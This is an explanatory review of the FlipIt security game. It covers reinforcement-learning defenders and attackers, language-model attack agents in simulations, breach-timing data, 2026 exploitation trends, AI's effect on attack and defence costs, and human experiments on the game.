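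Another version of the algorithm handles attacks that have a cost. The attacker stays away when the interval is too short to recover that cost, and the defender can discover this only by trying short intervals. A patient attacker could interfere here too, by attacking at a loss until the defender concludes that short intervals don't deter attacks. The model rules this out by assuming the attacker considers only the current round.

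### Learning one move at a time

The bandit algorithm chooses a whole interval in advance, whereas QFlip, a strategy by Oakley and Oprea, decides at every time step, or tick, whether to move or wait. In their work the learner was a last-move attacker. The rules are the same for both players, so a defender could use the method if it could tell from its logs when the last break-in happened.

QFlip is a form of Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It keeps a table with an estimate Q of how good each action is in each situation, or state. The state can be the time since the opponent's last known move, the time since the learner's own last move, or both. If k is the learner's move cost, the rewards are:

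- 0 for waiting
- −k for a flop
- (ρ − k)/c for a successful move, where ρ is the opponent's average interval and c is a constant

Ideally, the reward for a successful move would be how long the player then stays in control, but the learner can't know when the opponent will move next. Oakley and Oprea found by experiment that a fixed reward worked best.

After receiving a reward r, the learner updates its estimate for the action it took:

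new Q = old Q + (r + w·M − old Q)/n.

M is the highest estimate in the state that follows, w is the weight given to the future, and n is the number of times the learner has taken this action in this state. If w is 0, the estimate is the average of the rewards so far. The learner usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random to gather information. It does this less often as it revisits a state.

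#### Finding a regular schedule

Oakley and Oprea proved that, with w = 0, QFlip ends up playing the best possible strategy against a periodic opponent whose interval δ is longer than k. The state is the time since the opponent's last known move. (Their theorem names the learner's own last move instead, but the proof uses the opponent's.)

A move up to δ ticks after the opponent's last one is always a flop. After trying such a move once, the learner estimates its value at −k, which is worse than the 0 for waiting, so it stops moving then. A move at δ + 1 ticks always succeeds, so its estimated value is positive and the learner repeats it. The proof also shows that the learner keeps returning to the δ + 1 state until it has tried moving there. In the long run, it therefore moves right after each of the opponent's moves and at no other time.

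Against a defender who moved every 50 ticks, and with a move cost of 25, QFlip came close to the best possible benefit of 0.48 after 8,000 ticks when it never experimented at random, and after 64,000 when it often did. If a tick is an hour, those times are 11 months and 7 years. A last-move attacker can therefore learn a regular schedule it knew nothing about at the start, in the faster case within 160 of the defender's moves.

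#### Random intervals

Against an exponential opponent who moves every 100 ticks on average, the best reply is to move every 53 ticks if a move costs 10 and every 389 if it costs 90. QFlip played almost optimally after 16,000 ticks at low move costs, but Oakley and Oprea ran it for up to 4 million ticks to get the same result at high move costs.

This success depends on the constant c, which they set to 5. With their other settings, the reward rule leads a learner with a move cost of 10 to move about every 49 ticks, for a benefit of 0.59, almost exactly the optimum. If c were 1, the reward for a successful move would equal its true average gain, but the learner would move about every 15 ticks and get a benefit of only 0.26. The learner gives so little weight to the future (w = 0.8 per tick) that it would move as soon as a move was likely to gain more than it cost, instead of waiting for a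 larger gain.

QFlip also did better than van Dijk and colleagues' Greedy rule. Its average benefit was 5 to 50 percent higher against periodic opponents, mainly because Greedy sometimes quits too early, and 15 percent higher against opponents that moved at uniformly distributed intervals. Oakley and Oprea say QFlip needs no prior information because it can estimate ρ by moving a few times at the start. In their experiments, however, they calculated ρ from the opponent's true distribution, so QFlip did have prior information about how often its opponent moved on average.

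### Training against many attackers

A table has a separate entry for every state, so it grows quickly as the player tracks more information. When QFlip tracked both players' last moves, it needed about 10 million ticks to come within 0.01 of its best version against opponents whose intervals between moves were uniformly or normally distributed. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. Researchers first applied one to FlipIt in 2020. It scored higher than Greedy against periodic and exponential players, and it learned to stop playing when its opponent moved so often that retaking the resource was not worth the move cost.

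Both methods learn by playing one fixed opponent for a long time. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) point out in *PoolFlip* that a real defender may have to deal with an unfamiliar attacker immediately. They built a version of FlipIt in which software players can train in advance against a pool of opponents.

PoolFlip adds an action called Check, which lets a player find out who holds a resource and when it last changed hands, without taking it. A defender could do this by scanning a machine or reading its logs. The software allows several resources, but all the published experiments use one. A game lasts 100 steps, and a player earns 1 point for each step in control, loses 2 for each move and loses 1 for each check.

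The pool contains five attackers that follow fixed rules. One moves every 4 steps, one moves in bursts of three, and one becomes more likely to move the longer it has waited. The other two check every 4 steps and retake the resource if they have lost it, either at once or after a delay.

#### How Flip-PSRO trains a defender

A defender trained against one attacker usually fails against others. Training against each attacker in turn, called iterated best response, tends to overfit to individual opponents. Cadet and colleagues instead adapted policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains a player against a weighted mixture of opponents and adjusts the weights as the player improves.

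Flip-PSRO can weight attackers by how long the defender keeps control instead of by points. The defender wins a game if it holds the resource for more than a set share of the time, such as 50 percent, and it trains more often against the attackers it beats least often. The researchers tested the trained defenders against the five attackers used in training and seven variants with different timing.

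| Defender | Average points, training attackers | Average points, unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | not tested |
| Best fixed rule | 13.8 | not tested |
| Iterated best response | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, all attackers equally often | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, 50 percent control target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Flip-PSRO, 70 percent control target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

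Cadet and colleagues report that Flip-PSRO defenders are twice as effective as the baselines against an attack they have not seen, based on 32.3 points compared with 14.2 for iterated best response. Most of the improvement comes from mixing the attackers, since the equal mixture already reaches 27.2.

The seven attackers not seen in training follow the same rules as the training attackers, and six of them act less often. The seventh moves in bursts of six instead of three. Against it, the best defender earned 4.2 points, and the other three defenders tested lost between 11 and 19. The test is therefore good evidence that a defender can handle slower versions of familiar attackers, but poor evidence that it can handle more aggressive ones.

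No attacker in the pool ever quits, however much it loses. When a move costs each player 2 steps, a defender who moves every 4 steps would make the game unprofitable for any blind attacker. An attacker that took its costs into account would quit, and the defender would earn about 50 points, more than the specialists' average. A defender trained only against attackers that never quit cannot learn that moving this often can drive an attacker out.

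#### Cheap checks and training against oneself

Cadet and colleagues also varied the cost of a check. When a check cost a twentieth as much as a move, the best fixed rule was to check at every step and retake the resource as soon as it was lost. A defender that can detect break-ins cheaply and reliably therefore doesn't need a schedule for re-securing.

The pool can also grow during training by adding earlier versions of the defender as opponents. When checks used few points, this made the defender worse against the original five attackers. It learned early to check often and retake the resource, and two versions of it then kept retaking control from each other. If each moved every second step, each would gain 1 point and lose 2.1 in every two steps, so both would do better not to play. Cadet and colleagues got their best results with the fixed pool, but they expect this kind of training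 to be more useful in games with more actions.

Nobody has yet tested Flip-PSRO on several machines at once. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, Lanier and Vorobeychik adapt the same family of methods to very large simulated networks. Their program first selects a small group of promising devices, then searches for good actions only on those.

### When the attacker learns too

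A learned defender can look perfect against fixed attackers but not against one trained to beat it. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, showed this in a simulated company network of 13 machines. The defender in this simulation monitors the network and sees many attacks, unlike the defender in FlipIt. Two strong defenders completely stopped the two fixed attackers that came with the simulator.

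Potteiger and colleagues then trained new attackers, rewarding them for each stage of a break-in. One defender failed even against an attacker with no new abilities, which disrupted the critical server 66 percent of the time. The other defender withstood that attacker, but an attacker that could also use an exploit that monitoring detected 10 percent of the time instead of 95 disrupted the server 71 percent of the time.

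Potteiger and colleagues retrained the second defender against the learned attackers and the two original ones, and the learned attackers' success fell to between 0 and 8 percent. The defender became only slightly worse against the original attackers. But they did not train another attacker against the retrained defender, so the experiment shows that it can adapt to a known attacker, not that it would withstand a new one.

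*No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which an eavesdropper on a key exchange and a program that tries to detect it train in turns. After the last round, the researchers freeze the detector and train a new eavesdropper against it. According to the title, the training did not converge.

#### Attackers that use language models

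Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained a small language model to plan attacks on frozen defenders in two simulators. The model receives a summary of earlier attacks and writes a strategy, a second model turns it into a program, and the program's success determines the reward. In the first simulator, this attacker made the average loss of four learned defenders 628 percent worse than the standard attacker did. One defender's penalty rose from 202 to 2,084 points. An ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker, without a language model, made the average loss only 36 percent worse.

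In the second simulator, both kinds of attacker wiped out almost all of the defender's score, so the weakness is not limited to language-model attackers. Some of the attack programs stopped attacking a machine after repeated failures because it might be a decoy. As in Potteiger and colleagues' first test, the defenders could not adapt.

Learned attackers can be brittle too. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained attackers on five versions of a network that differed only in the machines' addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Some of the attackers that had to learn the network did much worse there. Attackers based on ready-made language models did best, though they sometimes repeated actions or got stuck on invalid ones. Changing addresses could therefore be an easy way to make some attackers start again, like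 the morphs in Jones and colleagues' game, but it would probably be less effective against language models.

None of these tests reproduces FlipIt's central difficulty, which is that the defender can't tell whether the attacker is already inside. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) comes closer to real conditions, with AI agents attacking and defending systems at the same time, but the defender always gets a 30-minute head start. The researchers suggest removing the head start in future work, so that the defender would not know how long the attacker has been there.

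#### What a fixed schedule still guarantees

FlipIt's theorems already cover an attacker who plays the best possible reply, and a learning attacker can do no better. A defender who commits to re-securing the system at regular intervals shorter than k1 therefore deters even a last-move attacker who has learned the schedule perfectly. The defender still needs to know a lower limit for k1, but not its exact value.

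Suppose the defender believes that k1 is somewhere between 1 and 2 days. Re-securing slightly more often than once a day deters every last-move attacker in that range. If the true value is 2 days, the defender could have halved the number of moves, and this is the most that learning k1 could save. The saving depends on the defender's own move cost:

| Defender's move cost k0 | Benefit when re-securing every day | Benefit when re-securing every 2 days, if k1 is 2 |
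|---|---|---|
| 0.1 days | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 days | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 days | 0.10 | 0.55 |

A defender with a low move cost gains little from learning and may prefer the safe schedule. A defender with a high move cost has much more to gain, but to find out how far it can slow down, it has to lengthen its intervals until attacks resume, and it needs some way to detect them.

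## Do real costs, delays and human choices match what the game assumes?

Anyone who wants to take a schedule from FlipIt has to supply four things first:

- **The defender's move cost, k0.** A company can work out the price of a move from wages and lost working hours. But it also needs to know what a day without an intruder is worth, and that is a guess unless it has already lost control and added up the damage.
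- **The attacker's move cost, k1.** This depends on the attacker's expenses and on the attacker's income from control, and neither appears in the defender's records. Underground markets quote prices for some things, such as stolen passwords, but these cover only part of k1.
- **What the attacker can see.** A company can test whether a reset is visible from outside, for instance through a failed login. It can't easily find out whether an intruder is reading its logs.
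- **A lasting contest.** The formulas assume an attacker who wants to keep control and returns after every eviction. A company learns this only if it catches the same intruder more than once.

No organisation appears to have published an account of using FlipIt to set its defence schedule. The closest are the worked examples by Bowers and colleagues, which combine one company's help-desk costs from 2004 with underground-market prices from 2008.

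### What breach records show about timing

Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for real timings in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of 5,856 reports of data breaches up to 2016. They kept the 1,795 incidents that involved malware or hacking. A report has to include the year of the incident, but other timing details are optional, and only 473 of the reports included any. Many of those gave a unit, such as "days", without a number.

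| What the report gives | Usable entries | Entries with an exact time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from break-in to discovery | 325 | 150 | 198 days on average; 33 percent within 60 days |
| Time to containment | 175 | 58, after dropping one of 10 years | 10.5 days on average; 22 percent within a day |
| Time from break-in to theft of data | 44 | 5 | From 2 days to 2 months |

The average discovery time of 198 days is probably too high for the breaches in the database. Farhang and Grossklags list 34 incidents with both a discovery and a containment time, and in 14 of them the victim discovered the break-in within "seconds" or "minutes". Those entries have no number, so they were left out of the average. If all 175 discarded entries had been discovered almost instantly, the average would be 91 days. On the other hand, the database omits breaches that nobody has discovered, which are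 the ones FlipIt is about.

The database defines containment time as running from the break-in, so it should always be longer than discovery time, but in many reports it is shorter. Farhang and Grossklags think the people who filled in the reports gave the time they spent on recovery instead. If so, the 10.5 days reflect how long a clean-up takes once it has started.

They found no usable timings in two other public databases and judged the evidence too thin for firm conclusions. In one industry study they cite, a leading antivirus program scanned more than 200,000 malware samples. The typical gap between a sample's release and its detection was 54 days, and 15 percent of the samples were still undetected after 180 days.

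#### Estimating the defender's cost from past breaches

Three of the incidents also have enough financial detail for a rough estimate of k0, which is the cost of response and recovery divided by the cost of a day without control. That daily cost is the other recorded losses divided by the number of days until discovery.

| Incident | Time until discovery | Response and recovery | Other recorded losses | Implied k0 |
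|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 18 months | $256 million | $78 million | about 5 years |
| July 2013 | 15 days | $1.6 million | $2.1 million | 11 days |
| November 2013 | 1 month | $18 million | $225 million | 2.4 days |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 700. Part of the reason is that recovering from a public breach costs much more than a planned reinstallation, so all three are likely to be too high for a routine move. The losses also include one-off costs, such as legal fees, that don't depend on how long the intruder stays. A company that copied its k0 from someone else's breach could easily misjudge which side of every threshold in the theory it is on.

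### Adding delays to the game

Farhang and Grossklags build a version of FlipIt with three delays. An attack takes a protection time *p* to succeed. Once the defender starts a check, finding the intruder takes a detection time *d*, and removing it takes a reaction time *r*. The defender checks the system at intervals of δ0, at a cost of c per check, and pays k0 for a reset only if a check finds an intruder. The attacker attacks at intervals of δ1.

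If the defender checks often enough to deal with each attack before the next one, it resets once per attack. A check that falls during the attack finds nothing, so the intruder stays until the first check after the attack has succeeded. That wait is δ0/2 on average, however long the attack took. The intruder therefore holds the system for δ0/2 + d + r per attack, and the defender's benefit is

β0 = 1 − (δ0/2 + d + r + k0)/δ1 − c/δ0.

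The protection time no longer appears in the formula, so Farhang and Grossklags advise a defender in this situation to work on faster detection and reaction. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval between checks, √(2·c·δ1). This is the formula for a blind defender's resets in the basic game, with the cost of a check replacing the cost of a reset.

Suppose an attacker strikes every 60 days, a reset costs 1 day of control, a check costs 0.1 days, and detection and reaction together take 2 days. The defender should check every 3.5 days, for a benefit of 0.89. A defender who couldn't check would reset the system every 11 days, for a benefit of 0.82.

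Checking is less useful for deterrence. Each attack gains the attacker δ0/2 + d + r − k1, so if detection and reaction together (d + r) take longer than k1, attacking is worthwhile no matter how often the defender checks. With k1 at 1.5 days, the attacker in the example would never give up under checking, but would give up if the defender made blind resets slightly more often than every 3 days.

The database's discovery times can't be used as the model's *d*, because they are measured from the break-in and so include the wait for the next check. A defender who entered 198 days as *d* would count that wait twice. The model also treats all three delays as fixed and assumes every check finds any intruder present, although the recorded discovery times range from seconds to years.

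### How fast attackers and defenders moved in 2026

More recent studies have much larger samples, but they measure how long software flaws last, not how long break-ins last. Most rely on the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw its own number.

Google's threat analysts published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) at the end of September. According to Greig's (2026) news report on the study, monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The analysts attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning published flaws into exploits, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. In one case, an AI agent run by a security company found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers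 was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it within seven days.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), covers 495 flaws of any age for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. Attackers were exploiting 23 percent of the flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45 percent in six months.

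Counts of exploited flaws vary widely between sources. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, and about 420 of them (47.7 percent) had identifiers for that year. Google's figure for 2025 is 127.

The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days to patch the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data come from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, and cover flaws disclosed in the two years before February 2026. Moody's warned that attackers may have become faster since then and that patching times may also have changed.

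Attackers don't always need to hurry. Cisco Talos (2026) reported that 46 percent of the flaws under active attack in mid-2026 dated from 2025 or earlier.

The 87-day figure is closer to the life of an exploit. It can't serve as the defender's interval in FlipIt, because patching doesn't evict an intruder. None of these studies recorded how often organisations reinstall machines or replace keys, which is the rate α0 that the game is about.

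#### Flaws that AI finds

Garrity also asked whether attackers favour flaws found by AI tools. He combined his own record of disclosures credited to Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing uses AI to search for flaws, with a list kept by Berkeley researchers. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws in the combined sample, or 1.3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent of all flaws in the half-year. He concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to attract attacks.

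The two percentages measure slightly different things. The 1.4 percent figure is the number of flaws first exploited in the half-year, including those published earlier, divided by the roughly 35,000 published in it. Counting only the 200 or so exploited within a month of publication gives about 0.6 percent, half the rate for AI-found flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2 percent, so the sample is too small to settle the question. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) adds that the main AI search programmes ran for only part of the period. Glasswing started in April, and similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI started in May.

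According to a Google study reported by Mascellino (2026) in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, flaws found by AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. Such flaws fit FlipIt's assumption of complete compromise.

### What AI does to the two move costs

When both players are blind, the defender's prospects depend on the ratio of k1 to k0, so cheaper attacks matter only if defence doesn't become cheaper at the same pace. There is evidence on both sides, but nobody has measured either cost directly.

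The attacker's cost per move, k1, seems to be falling. Google's analysts think attackers may now find it easier to have a language model compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program than to look for new zero-days. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyse flaws and test exploits, and so built a collection of exploits too large to manage without AI. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift towards autonomous attacks. Moody's expects small and mid-sized companies to become worth attacking as the effort per attack falls.

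A break-in can also make the next one cheaper. In a 2025 espionage campaign, attackers stole intellectual property that may have included the source code of companies' products. Google's analysts point out that the attackers could use it to find new flaws. The basic game leaves out this effect.

But not all cheap exploits work. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025, 16.5 percent more than the year before. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of it misleading or useless. An attacker gains nothing from halving the cost of an attempt if each attempt is also half as likely to succeed. Moody's says that computing costs and restricted access to the best models still hold back fully autonomous attacks, but it expects these barriers to be temporary.

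The evidence for cheaper defence mostly concerns finding flaws. Google uses the AI tools Big Sleep, CodeMender and OSS-Fuzz to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Garrity expects that giving defenders the most advanced models will help them more than it helps attackers. But repair has lagged behind discovery. VulnCheck (2026) followed 1,611 AI-discovered findings subject to a 90-day disclosure deadline, and by 21 July software makers had released patches for 27 of them. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June and 622 in July, so its customers had about three times as many fixes to install, even if each patch cost them less.

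#### When only part of the defender's cost falls

When a defender commits to a schedule against a blind attacker, the formulas depend heavily on the ratio. The first row of the table is the familiar example.

| Change | k0 | k1 | Best interval to announce | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 1.5 days | just under 3 days | nearly 0.67 |
| Only defence becomes ten times cheaper | 0.1 days | 1.5 days | just under 3 days | nearly 0.97 |
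| Both become ten times cheaper | 0.1 days | 0.15 days | just under 7 hours 12 minutes | nearly 0.67 |
| Only attacks become ten times cheaper | 1 day | 0.15 days | 53 days | 0.02 |
| Attacks become ten times cheaper, and so does half of the defender's cost | 0.55 days | 0.15 days | 16 days | 0.03 |

If both costs fall equally, the defender keeps its benefit, but only by re-securing the system ten times as often. The last row is probably more realistic. AI can reduce the labour cost of a reinstallation, but it does less about the disruption, such as the hours when nobody can use the machine or the time staff spend logging in again. In the example, the defender's cost nearly halves, but the defender still goes from driving the attacker out to barely holding the system. Defenders therefore have good reason to reduce disruption, for instance by running services on several machines and replacing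 them one at a time.

Patching speed matters too, and the earlier example of an attacker who has to replace each patched exploit leads to a general formula. Suppose that finding an exploit costs the attacker S days of control, and that defenders close each flaw after L days. An attacker who pays k1 per use then gives up when the defender re-secures more often than every

2·k1 / (1 − S/L)²

days, provided that S is smaller than L. The table takes k1 as 2 days and, as a rough guide, Moody's median of 87 days as the life of an exploit.

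| Cost of finding an exploit | Life of a flaw | Interval that drives the attacker out |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 87 days | 42 days |
| 15 days | 87 days | 6 days |
| 15 days | 22 days | 40 days |

If AI cuts the cost of finding exploits to a quarter and patching stays as slow, the defender has to re-secure seven times as often. If patching also becomes four times faster, almost nothing changes. The US government is pushing for faster patching. According to Garrity, a recent directive from its cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. The search costs in the table are invented, though, and the time a flaw lasts in one organisation can be very different from the median.

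### How people play FlipIt

The theory also assumes that both players choose the best available timing. Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, tested this with 310 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each played six 20-second rounds, the first for practice, against a computer program that moved at a fixed interval of 1 to 5 seconds that varied between rounds. The instructions didn't identify the opponent as a program.

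Players earned 100 points for each second in control and lost 100 points per move, so the move cost for both sides was equal to 1 second of control. Each time a player moved, the screen showed everything that had happened up to then. The human players were therefore like an attacker with full information facing a defender who moves on a regular schedule, and their best reply was to move immediately after each of the program's moves.

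Participants started each paid round with 10 cents and received 1 cent more for every 100 points by which they beat the program. A perfect player would have earned 30 cents a round, and a player who never moved would have averaged between 2 and 3 cents. Participants averaged 11 cents, 1 cent more than they would have earned for a tie.

Telling people about the opponent helped only a little. Players who knew only that the program moved at regular intervals earned 1.5 cents more per round than players who knew nothing about it. Those who also knew the interval and the time of the first move had all the information needed for perfect play, but earned only 1.4 cents more than the uninformed players. Players who knew the interval but not the starting time earned 0.6 cents more than the uninformed, a difference that could be due to chance. Nochenson and Grossklags suspect that some participants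 didn't make full use of the instructions.

The payment rule also departed from FlipIt by rewarding the difference between the two scores. This made a second of control worth 200 points, 100 gained by the player and 100 lost by the program. A move therefore broke even if it won half a second of control instead of a full second, which encouraged people to move more often than the original game would.

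#### Moving too early

Grossklags and Reitter (2014), in *How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game*, added a second experiment with 151 people who saw only the result of their latest move and had to remember the rest. These players earned about 1.9 cents less per round. Excluding five people who had taken part twice, the two experiments together covered 456 players and 2,736 rounds.

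Grossklags and Reitter report that players gained about 2 cents with each further round. This overstates the gain, because their equation also subtracts an amount that grows with the player's age. For a player of average age and attitude to risk, the gain is about 0.4 cents per round, so people learned slowly.

*The Positive Impact of Task Familiarity, Risk Propensity, and Need For Cognition* (Reitter and Grossklags, 2019), a later analysis of the same data, compared when people moved with when the program did. Only 230 of the 456 players did better than the program, which never reacted to what they did. Players moved most often just after the program did, but those who lost some of their starting money moved most often just before the program did.

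Moving early is much worse than moving late. If the program moves every 3 seconds, a player who always moves 0.3 seconds after it holds the board for 90 percent of the time. A player who always moves 0.3 seconds before it makes just as many moves but holds the board for 10 percent. A player unsure of the opponent's timing should therefore aim to be a little late, but many players didn't.

People who described themselves as willing to take risks improved more with practice, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking earned about 0.8 cents more per round. These effects were small compared with the 19 cents by which the average player fell short of perfect play.

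The experiments are weak evidence that a regular schedule is safe for a defender. The program came close to a draw with opponents who could see when it had moved, but the rounds were short, with between 4 and 20 moves by the program, and Nochenson and Grossklags expected people in longer games to find the best reply almost always. Oakley and Oprea's learning program found the best reply without being told the schedule, and an attacker can use software instead of relying on their own sense of time.

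All three papers use the same opponent, who moves at regular intervals, so they don't show how people respond to random intervals or to an opponent who adapts. No one in these experiments played the blind defender, who has to keep paying for moves without ever learning whether they were necessary.
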